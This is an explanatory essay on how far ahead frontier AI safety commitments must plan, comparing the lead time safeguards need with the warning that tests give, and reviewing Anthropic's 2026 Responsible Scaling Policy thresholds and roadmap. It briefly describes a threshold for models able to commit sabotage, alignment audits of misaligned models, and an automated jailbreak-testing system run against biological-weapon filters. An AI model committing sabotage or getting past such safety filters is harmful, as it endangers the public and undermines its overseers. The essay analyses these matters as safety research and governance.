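# How far ahead AI safety commitments should look

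## Safety commitments, capability thresholds and lead times

Several AI companies have promised in writing to strengthen their safeguards once their models become able to do serious damage. Building those safeguards can take far longer than publishing the promise. In September 2023, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy described a package of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack. Anthropic activated the package 20 months later, in May 2025, for its new model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was to test its models for signs of the next danger level every three months.

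Twenty months is an imprecise measure of how long the work took. Anthropic had begun some of the security measures before it published the policy, and by its own assessment none of its earlier models needed the full set. The gap between three months and twenty still matters, because a company that waits for a worrying test result before starting the work has to finish it quickly.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

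A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe the frontier as the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and expect these systems to have the most hazardous and least predictable capabilities. A capability is something a model can do, such as writing working software or talking a beginner through a laboratory procedure. Developers often discover a capability only after they have trained a model, and sometimes only after they have released it, which is why testing is such a large part of their safety policies.

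A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on the safeguards those risks require. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The most useful comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It counts how many of twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements.

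All twelve frameworks cover safeguards on released models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the framework itself. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, meaning defined levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine frameworks also contain conditions for holding back a release, and eight contain conditions for stopping development altogether. Because three of the twelve have no capability thresholds, a company can have a framework without having made the kind of promise described below.

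Twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also counted twelve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled within the year. Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which include a promise to publish a framework. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung have published related documents that METR does not count as frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral, DeepSeek,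 Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had not published a full framework.

Twelve may now be an undercount, because laws now require part of this practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that since January 1, 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, and that New York has passed a similar act.

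### From test to threshold to safeguard

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which promise that if a model reaches a given capability, given safeguards will be in place. The standard account, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), adds that the developer will, where necessary, delay releasing or developing the model until the safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and had helped develop the idea with METR in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

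Karnofsky worked through one example in detail, the danger of a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire", is the point at which the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In a footnote, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

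The next step is to find out whether a model is near that point. The ideal experiment would ask ordinary people to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers either set volunteers laboratory tasks that involve a harmless organism or, at much lower cost, ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to manage the real thing, and the developer can carry on. A pass proves much less, since answering questions is a long way from guiding someone through months of laboratory work, but it does remove the developer's simplest reason to believe that the model can't help build the weapon.

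If the model does have the capability, the developer must put two safeguards in place. It may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and it must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Until it can do both, it should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky noted that this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the threshold.

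In practice, developers have not always waited for proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold before strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Its policy also covered models that it could not show to be far enough below the threshold, and it chose to act early. OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 for a similar reason, according to Bengio and colleagues: their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that works this way needs its safeguards ready by the time it can no longer rule out the danger, which may be well before anyone can demonstrate it.

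A small group of people developed the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, when METR was still called ARC Evals. METR credited much of the content to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Anthropic acknowledged him and METR in its policy. Karnofsky attributed the term "if-then commitments" to another paper, most likely the one by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who called on the major companies to make such commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived.

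Much of the appeal of conditional promises is that people can sign them without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive, if ever. Someone who expects such models next year expects the promise to bring strong safeguards soon, while someone who never expects them expects it to require little beyond some testing. METR made the same case in 2023. But the promised safeguards still take months or years of work, and someone has to decide when to start.

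### Lead time, warning time, buffer and commitment horizon

A bakery can illustrate four terms that help to make this precise. Suppose a baker has one oven, and its burner wears out gradually. The oven normally takes 30 minutes to heat. Once it takes 60, it no longer gets hot enough for bread. The baker times it every Monday, and her maintenance plan is to order a new burner when heating takes 45 minutes. The supplier needs six weeks to deliver and fit one, but the heating time rises from 45 minutes to 60 in four weeks.

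| Term | Meaning | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | The time from the decision to prepare a safety measure until it works | Six weeks |
| Warning time | The time between the first accepted sign that a threshold is near and the crossing of it | Four weeks |
| Buffer | The margin between the test result that triggers action and the threshold itself | 15 minutes of heating time |
| Commitment horizon | The furthest date or capability level for which a commitment fixes what someone will do | The worn-out burner; the plan has nothing on replacing the oven |

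The baker follows her plan exactly and has no bread for two weeks. More frequent checks would not have helped much, because the plan lets her order too late.

A buffer is easy to confuse with warning time. It is measured in the same units as the test, and the warning it gives depends on how fast the test result changes. If the burner wore out twice as fast, the same 15-minute buffer would give the baker two weeks' warning instead of four.

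Anthropic's 2023 policy included a buffer measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, with better training methods counted as extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the level that worried it, and to repeat them at every fourfold increase. A model that passed the trigger point just after one test could be almost four times beyond it by the next, so the remaining gap to the worrying level would be a factor of about 1.5.

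In 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that each year spending on training grew threefold, chips delivered 1.4 times as much computing for the same money, and training methods became 2.5 times as efficient. Together these make about tenfold growth a year in effective compute, so a model line would cover a sixfold buffer in roughly nine months. This assumes smooth growth, but real training runs come in large steps, so a particular buffer could be crossed much sooner.

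### Dates, capability levels and standing processes

A company can tie a safety commitment to a date, a capability level or a routine that it repeats, and most frameworks mix the three. The three types fail in different ways, and any of them can extend far into the future or hardly at all.

Commitments with dates are the easiest to check. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place nine months later, in Paris in February 2025. A company could also commit to a much later date, for instance by promising to secure its weights against foreign intelligence services by 2030. But a date doesn't move when the technology speeds up, so a company can meet its deadline after the safeguard was already needed.

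A commitment tied to a capability level takes effect when a model reaches that level, whenever that happens. Anthropic set no date for ASL-3, although it guessed in 2023 that the level's requirements might begin to constrain it within a year or two. In that first policy, ASL-3 was one level above the models of the day. Anthropic left the next level, ASL-4, to be defined later, but before it trained its first ASL-3 model, because it thought definitions written too early would not hold up with experience. METR sketched a commitment that covers much more distant capabilities, to pause indefinitely if AI became able to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research and so reach that point sooner. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines levels with dates, as companies that follow it define at least one risk tier that their models have not yet reached and estimate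 when they might pass it.

Standing processes have no end point, which can make them look more far-sighted than they are. Examples include testing every three months and the quarterly report on the policy that a designated Anthropic officer owed the board. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported in September 2026 that six companies had signed a pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Some processes may run for decades while each round covers only the current model, while others may require a company to look several years ahead each time. Anthropic's first policy had something of the second kind, a commitment to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Judging by its title, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which became a central part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* when it was rewritten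 in 2026, is also of this kind.

### When preparation has to start

An if-then commitment doesn't specify when the work must start. Karnofsky hoped companies would estimate when a capability will arrive and staff their security and safety teams early enough to be ready. He quoted Anthropic as saying it had to greatly expand hiring in several teams to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. But a company could also read the commitment as permission to wait until a test comes back positive before it starts preparing. In that case, the commitment works only if the time needed to prepare (lead time) is shorter than the warning time.

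A company that stops development when the test comes back positive does not face this condition, because its models get no closer to the threshold while the work goes on. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all included some provision for pausing in their early frameworks. But by July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that these three and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Without a pause, a company has only the time between the warning and the threshold to finish the work.

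Starting early has risks too. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Companies face much the same choice over safeguards. Some safeguards may also have no predictable lead time. METR warned in 2023 that protection against the most extreme capabilities might need advances in basic science that could take a long time. Whether a commitment can work therefore depends on how long the safeguard takes to prepare and how much warning the company will get, neither of which is settled by the commitment's wording.

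## Working out how early preparation must start

A safeguard is ready in time if an organization can decide to build it, and finish building it, before AI models cross the capability threshold:

decision delay + lead time ≤ time left before the threshold

The decision delay is the time an organization spends accepting that it must act, agreeing on a plan and finding the money. It is easy to leave out of an estimate because nobody is building anything yet. The paper *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states need to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before models cross a threshold. An organization that settles these questions in advance has less to argue about when the warning comes.

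Shops solve the same problem when they reorder stock. A shop that sells ten bags of flour a day and waits five days for a delivery will sell about 50 bags before the new flour arrives. The owner adds safety stock, say 20 bags, in case of a busy week or a late truck, and so reorders when 70 bags remain, a level stock managers call the reorder point.

The baker with the worn-out burner set her reorder point too late. Her oven's heating time rises by 3.75 minutes a week, so it rises by 22.5 minutes during the six weeks she waits for a new burner. To have the burner before the heating time reaches 60 minutes, she must order when it reaches 37.5 minutes, not 45. Because she checks only on Mondays, the heating time can rise another 3.75 minutes before she notices, so a safe trigger is about 34 minutes.

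### Choosing a date under uncertainty

Unlike the baker, who knows how fast her burner wears out, an AI company has only a capability timeline with a range of possible dates, so it must choose which one to plan for. Operations researchers have a standard method for such choices, the newsvendor rule. A newspaper seller must decide each morning how many papers to buy without knowing how many she will sell. If she buys too few, she loses sales, and if she buys too many, she throws papers away. The best number depends on how likely each mistake is and how much it costs. Baker and Trietsch (2024), in *Research Notes for Chapter 19*, trace the rule to a 1951 inventory model by Arrow, Harris and Marschak, and describe how later researchers used it to schedule projects.

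Suppose a company plans to have a safeguard ready on a certain date. If models cross the threshold before then, each month of delay adds to the losses. If they cross it afterwards, the company spends the months in between maintaining a safeguard it doesn't need yet, which ties up equipment, takes staff away from other work, and annoys customers with restrictions.

Now suppose the company moves its planned date back by one month. If models have not crossed the threshold by then, it saves a month of early cost. If they have, it pays for another month of lateness. Call the chance that they have already crossed it P. The expected saving is (1 − P) × early cost, and the expected loss is P × late cost. Postponing pays as long as the saving is larger. P rises as the planned date moves back, so the two eventually become equal, at

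P = early cost / (early cost + late cost)

The company should aim to be ready on the date when the chance that models have crossed the threshold reaches this value.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, so P is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The forecast chance of crossing the threshold is 10 percent within 9 months and 50 percent within 24 months. The safeguard has a lead time of 18 months, and the company needs another 2 months to make the decision.

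| | Planning for the 10 percent date | Planning for the 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard ready | In 9 months | In 24 months |
| Building starts | 9 months ago | In 6 months |
| Decision process starts | 11 months ago | In 4 months |

The company should have started 11 months ago. If it had planned for the median date instead, it would think it had four months to spare.

If work on the safeguard starts today, it will be ready in month 20. Assuming the chance rises steadily between the two forecast points, there is a 39 percent chance that models will have crossed the threshold by then. Waiting the four months that the median plan seems to allow would add an expected loss equal to that of having the safeguard ready about 14 months early.

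*Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (Noland and Small, 1995) models a commuter who makes a similar choice without knowing how long the drive will take. In the simplest version of the model, the commuter's optimal probability of being late is the newsvendor ratio, whatever the traffic. But a commuter with less predictable traffic has to leave earlier to keep the probability that low. Likewise, a company that does not know how long its safeguard will take to build needs an additional margin for that uncertainty. *The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström) shows that the lowest achievable expected cost in such a problem rises linearly with the standard deviation of the duration. Better estimates of lead times are therefore worth paying for, even if the average stays the same.

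### Converting lead time into capability growth

Many triggers in frontier safety frameworks are test results, so a company also needs to know how far its models will advance during the lead time. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lead time of L months. The doubling times below are again only examples.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
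|---|---|---|
| Growth during an 18-month lead time | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| Growth during 23 months (adding a 2-month decision delay and 3 months between tests) | 10-fold | 54-fold |
| Warning time from a buffer of two doublings | 14 months | 8 months |

One such measure is the METR time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a time horizon of 160 hours, or one working month. To be sure of 23 months' warning, it would have to act when the time horizon reached about 16 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 3 hours if it doubles every four.

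The buffer is very sensitive to the doubling time, which is in the exponent. If a company sets its trigger at 16 hours and progress then speeds up to a doubling every four months, it will have 13 months to prepare instead of 23, and its safeguard will be ten months late. A company could protect itself by assuming the faster rate from the start, which would put the trigger at 3 hours. But that trigger would go off for models that hardly anyone considers dangerous, and the people who approve the spending may not take it seriously.

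### The critical path

A lead time of 18 months is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, not 18 months of continuous work on one thing. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the audit office of the US Congress, calls this chain the critical path. The method goes back to the 1950s. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) separated planning from scheduling, and defined planning as stating what must happen and in what order, before setting dates.

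Here is an invented plan for a security upgrade that takes 18 months:

| Step | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system | 3 | The decision |
| Order and receive equipment | 10 | Design |
| Hire engineers | 5 | The decision |
| Write the software | 6 | Hiring |
| Install everything | 3 | Equipment and software |
| Outside testers attack it; engineers fix the faults | 2 | Installation |

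Design, equipment, installation and testing add up to 18 months. Hiring and software can run alongside design and equipment, and together with installation and testing they take 16 months. If the company doubles its programming budget and halves the software time, it gains nothing, because the equipment still arrives in month 13. If it pays the supplier to deliver in six months instead of ten, it gains only two months, because the software then delays installation. Project managers call paying to speed up a step "crashing", and each step has a minimum time that more money can't shorten.

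If the company had to be ready in 9 months, as in the newsvendor example, the decision would take 2 of them and installation and testing another 5. That would leave 2 months for all the design, purchasing, hiring and programming, unless the company also shortened installation and testing. This looks close to impossible, so the realistic choices are to accept more risk or to slow the models down.

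Research can be harder to speed up than construction. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and researchers may also need one answer before they can ask the next question. The philosopher Toby Ord called this problem "serial depth" in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He was least certain of this part of his argument, and he noted that the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. A more recent estimate for AI safety is in the same range. In one scenario in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that gave all its computing power to safety research would still need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a set ceiling.

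The newsvendor rule also helps to decide which steps to start first. Trietsch (2006) extended it to projects with many steps, and Baker and Trietsch give a proof. For each step, the company divides the monthly cost of starting it early by the sum of all the steps' monthly early-start costs and the cost of a month's lateness. The result is the probability of that step holding up the project that the company should accept. Suppose three steps that can run in parallel cost 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 units for each month they start early, and a month's lateness costs 9 units. The company should accept a 1 percent chance that the first step holds up the project, 3 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. Steps that are cheap to start early should therefore start so early that they almost never cause a delay. In a security upgrade, these might include comparing suppliers, drafting contracts and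 writing the design.

### When no trigger is early enough

The baker's oven heats in 30 minutes when the burner is new. As the burner wears, heating takes 3.75 minutes longer each week, so it reaches 60 minutes after eight weeks. If her supplier needed nine weeks to deliver a new burner, she would run out of bread even if she ordered on the day the wear began. No heating time would work as a trigger for ordering, so she would have to keep a spare burner.

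An AI company is in the same position when the lead time, the decision delay and the gap between tests add up to more than the time between the first sign its tests can detect and the threshold. This can happen because the trigger has already passed, as it would have in the time-horizon example if today's models could do 20-hour tasks. The test may also show nothing until the capability is nearly complete. Or a single training run may take a model past the whole buffer, so that the test result that should have given months of warning comes when the model is already dangerous.

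In these cases, a company cannot have the safeguard ready on time through an if-then commitment unless it also promises to stop development. Without such a promise, it has to start work on a fixed date, which is today in the newsvendor example. It can still leave later steps conditional. For example, it might design the system, hire the engineers and order the equipment now, then use test results to decide when to impose the restrictions that customers will notice.

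A company that starts preparing unconditionally loses some of the broad support that if-then commitments can attract, because someone who expects no dangerous models for 20 years has good reason to object to buying equipment now.

### Costs that nobody can measure

The decision depends less than one might expect on the nine-to-one ratio, which looks like a guess because nobody knows how much harm a month without an adequate safeguard would do. In the newsvendor example, a company that starts today has a 39 percent chance of being late. That is the best plan only if a month of lateness is about 1.5 times as bad as a month of earliness. Anyone who thinks the ratio is higher than 1.5 should want to start immediately, whether they would put it at three or three hundred.

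The rule also assumes that losses build up evenly, month by month, but a single catastrophic attack in the first week of lateness could do most of the damage. Noland and Small's formula accounts for this with a fixed penalty for being late at all. If models are equally likely to cross the threshold in any of the next 50 months, and a month of lateness is nine times as bad as a month of earliness, the company should accept a 10 percent chance of being late when there is no fixed penalty. With a penalty equal to 20 months of earliness, it should accept 6 percent. With a penalty equal to 50 months of earliness, or only about five and a half months of lateness, the acceptable chance falls to zero, and the company should have its safeguard ready today.

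A harder problem is that the company bears most of the burden of preparing early, while the harm from preparing late falls largely on the public. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same mismatch in preparing for failures, where a few must slow down or keep capacity on standby and everyone benefits. A company that counts only its own losses might treat being late as no worse than being early, a ratio of one to one. It would then plan for the median date and conclude, correctly by its own accounting, that it can wait four months. Liability or regulation could change this, but better forecasts would not.

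### Forecasts that disagree

Suppose a second forecaster expects slower progress and puts the 10 percent date at 36 months and the median at ten years. On that forecast, the company can wait 16 months before it starts to decide. If it gives both forecasters equal weight, the combined chance reaches 10 percent at about month 13, so the company should still have started about seven months ago. The combined date is much closer to the faster forecast than to the slower one because, when being late is much worse than being early, the newsvendor rule depends on the early part of the forecast, where the slower forecaster adds almost no probability.

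Averaging works only if people agree on the weights, and they may not. Mengesha argues that planning from a single forecast tends to end in gridlock, because people cannot agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence, because they adopt one set and the future turns out differently. He prefers robust decision making, in which planners test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for strategies that work in most of them.

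Two possible futures are enough to show the idea, one in which models cross the threshold in month 12 and one in which they cross it in month 60. We can compare starting now with waiting a year, using the costs from the newsvendor example.

| | Threshold in month 12 | Threshold in month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now (ready in month 20) | 72 | 40 |
| Wait a year (ready in month 32) | 180 | 28 |

Waiting saves 12 units if progress is slow and loses 108 if it is fast. Someone would prefer waiting only if they thought slow progress was more than nine times as likely as fast progress.

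*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on forecasts of AI that matches human abilities, also treats the disagreement as real and partly impossible to resolve. It recommends matching the timing of a response to its subject, and says that security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities. That advice is sound for measures that take weeks. But if a measure takes 18 months to put in place, the capability must be demonstrated at least 18 months before the danger arrives. The report also warns that many preparations may not be finished in time under the shortest credible timelines.

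Uncertainty about a threshold can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which groups of players must invest together to avoid a disaster. When the players do not know where the threshold for disaster lies, their joint investment collapses, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Companies that each wait to see whether their rivals will pay for safeguards could behave the same way.

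### Obsolescence and the value of waiting

Early work can turn out to be useless because it is hard to see what a distant problem will look like. Ord called this difficulty "nearsightedness" and thought that specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He was writing when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and the argument is weaker when a threshold may be one or two years away. He also noted that general-purpose resources such as money, skills and political influence lose less value, because people can redirect them once the problem becomes clearer.

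The newsvendor rule can treat obsolescence as a higher cost of being early. If the need to update a safeguard doubles that cost from 1 unit to 2, the acceptable chance of lateness rises from 10 percent to 18 percent, and the target date moves from month 9 to month 12. The right starting point is still eight months in the past. Obsolescence matters more for work that a new type of model would make worthless, such as a filter trained on one model's outputs, than for secure buildings or experienced staff.

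The strongest argument for waiting is that new information may arrive. Bernanke (1980) studied irreversible investments in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. Investing now uses up the right to invest later, much as exercising a financial option uses up the option. He concluded that an investor should commit only when the cost of delay is greater than the chance that new information will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

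In the newsvendor example, a three-month delay has an expected cost of about 10 units. If building the wrong safeguard would waste 60 units, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of discovering the mistake within those three months is more than one in six. A company that expects the results of a decisive experiment next month might well be right to wait. But Bernanke also found that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. Disagreement about AI timelines has lasted for years, and a company that waits for it to end bears the cost of delay without gaining any information.

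Long lead times weaken the case for waiting. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electric utility that must decide when to build new plants without knowing how demand will grow. When a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty leads the utility to wait longer. When it takes eight years, uncertainty makes much less difference, and with plausible numbers it leads the utility to build slightly earlier. With long construction times, the utility may also do best to start building while it still has spare capacity, up to the amount by which it expects demand to grow during construction. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reports a similar pattern: uncertainty always delays investment if the lag is short, but enough of it speeds investment up if the lag is long.

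Electricity demand grows fairly smoothly and AI capabilities may not, so the utility's exact numbers don't apply to AI. The reasoning probably does, because a company with a long lead time can't respond quickly to bad news. The company can make starting early less expensive by committing in stages. In the hypothetical security upgrade, it could pay for three months of design before deciding whether to order the equipment. During those months it would learn more about the threat while already making progress on the 18-month upgrade.

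## How far ahead current lab frameworks look

A company that pays for design work before it has proof of danger needs to plan at least as far ahead as its longest lead time. Frontier safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for such plans. How far ahead a framework looks depends on the most advanced capability level the company has defined, whether it has decided which safeguards that level requires, and whether it has set any dates. Anthropic has published a lot about all three, and its 2026 documents show how quickly a company's planning horizon can shorten.

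### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the current version on December 2, when Anthropic last updated its policy page. It contains four capability thresholds:

- Known weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
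- New weapons: a model lets a well-funded team develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need.
- Sabotage: a model has enough access and independence in an important setting that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: a model can take over or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

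For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ little for known weapons, where Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ a lot for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, could use the model or steal its weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security of about SL4 on a scale from RAND, a US research institute, that runs from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the most capable states).

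Anthropic's own plan for that threshold consists of research projects on extreme security, central records of its AI development, alignment audits, better testing of its safeguards, and regular reports, but it sets no security level. Anthropic could finish all this work and still fall short of the recommended result. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

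Its reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence. This is a better argument against promising to pause than against promising to secure the weights. Good security reduces the risk from Anthropic's models whatever its competitors do, although it achieves less if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere.

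The automated research threshold has the most detailed definition. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the old rate, and AI research tools are a plausible cause of much of the increase. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one. For example, if computing power for training triples and training methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, that year brings ninefold progress, and a year at double the rate would bring 81-fold progress (nine times nine).

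In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a feedback loop in which better AI produces still faster progress, and it admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's policy has no threshold beyond automated research. The company no longer lists the specific controls that a future level will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer would have to make. This leaves room for better safeguards but makes lead times harder to estimate, because no one can schedule equipment purchases before the company specifies the equipment.

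### What Anthropic has bound itself to do

Anthropic's firmest promises concern reporting and governance. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. The information in a report may be up to 30 days old at publication. If Anthropic finds that an internal-only model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also explain changes to its roadmap and any goals it missed. If a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge it, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text.

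These reports are mainly about existing models. Each must outline how Anthropic will continue to monitor and reduce the risks, but there is no rule on how far ahead the outline must look. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models is more than sixty pages long, and its "Looking forward" part takes up about one page.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is less binding. Anthropic must maintain one and publish a redacted version, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and says it will grade its own progress in public. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research center, interprets the policy as committing Anthropic to pursue the relevant roadmap goals once it reaches the automated research threshold. Even then, Anthropic would only be promising to try, so missing a date would not break the commitment.

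Two promises to delay development remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon do so. The delay would last until it can show that it has contained the risk, but the promise lapses if it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards, and delay until it can. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most, though it wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in that case.

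Anthropic can also change the policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the policy therefore depends on trusting Anthropic, and that the softer commitments, such as regular Risk Reports and the roadmap, are the ones likely to matter. Anthropic publishes every change alongside the old text, so outsiders can at least check whether it has lowered a goal.

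### The roadmap's dates and its record

Anthropic last updated its roadmap on October 19, 2026. The page for retired goals, Anthropic's *Previous goals*, preserves their original wording and target dates. Together they give the following record:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; no follow-up goal |
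| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met; two projects |
| First phase of work on isolated networks | May 15, then September 30, 2026 | Moved once, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as met on July 8 |
| Alignment audits and checks on training data | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
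| Safeguard testing that beats outside testers | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Central, AI-monitored records of AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad security hardening | July 1, 2027 | Open; scope widened |
| Proposal on evaluators who work inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | New |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New |

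Anthropic kept most of its dates, but it judged its own results, and several of the early goals were easy. It had been "highly confident" of writing the data report and choosing the security projects. Both are useful first steps, but neither protects a model. The policy goal also produced a document, a proposal for regulating large developers (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal would cover companies that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic left open whether to add a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

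The goal on safeguard testing was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give forbidden answers. It wanted an internal method that found more serious jailbreaks than all these testers combined. Anthropic built an automated system and ran it on the eight questions from its bounty program, against three generations of the filters that block answers about biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human testers took weeks or months. This is the clearest success on the list, because Anthropic fixed the comparison in advance and had a working tool almost three months early.

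The work on isolated networks shows how a long project can lose out to more urgent ones. Anthropic wanted to know how its research would work on computers with no connection to outside networks. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on the broad security goal. It wrote that it doubted such networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototype environments, measured the loss of productivity and examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had not focused on the accompanying physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, which suggests that parts of the idea were more practical than it had thought in May.

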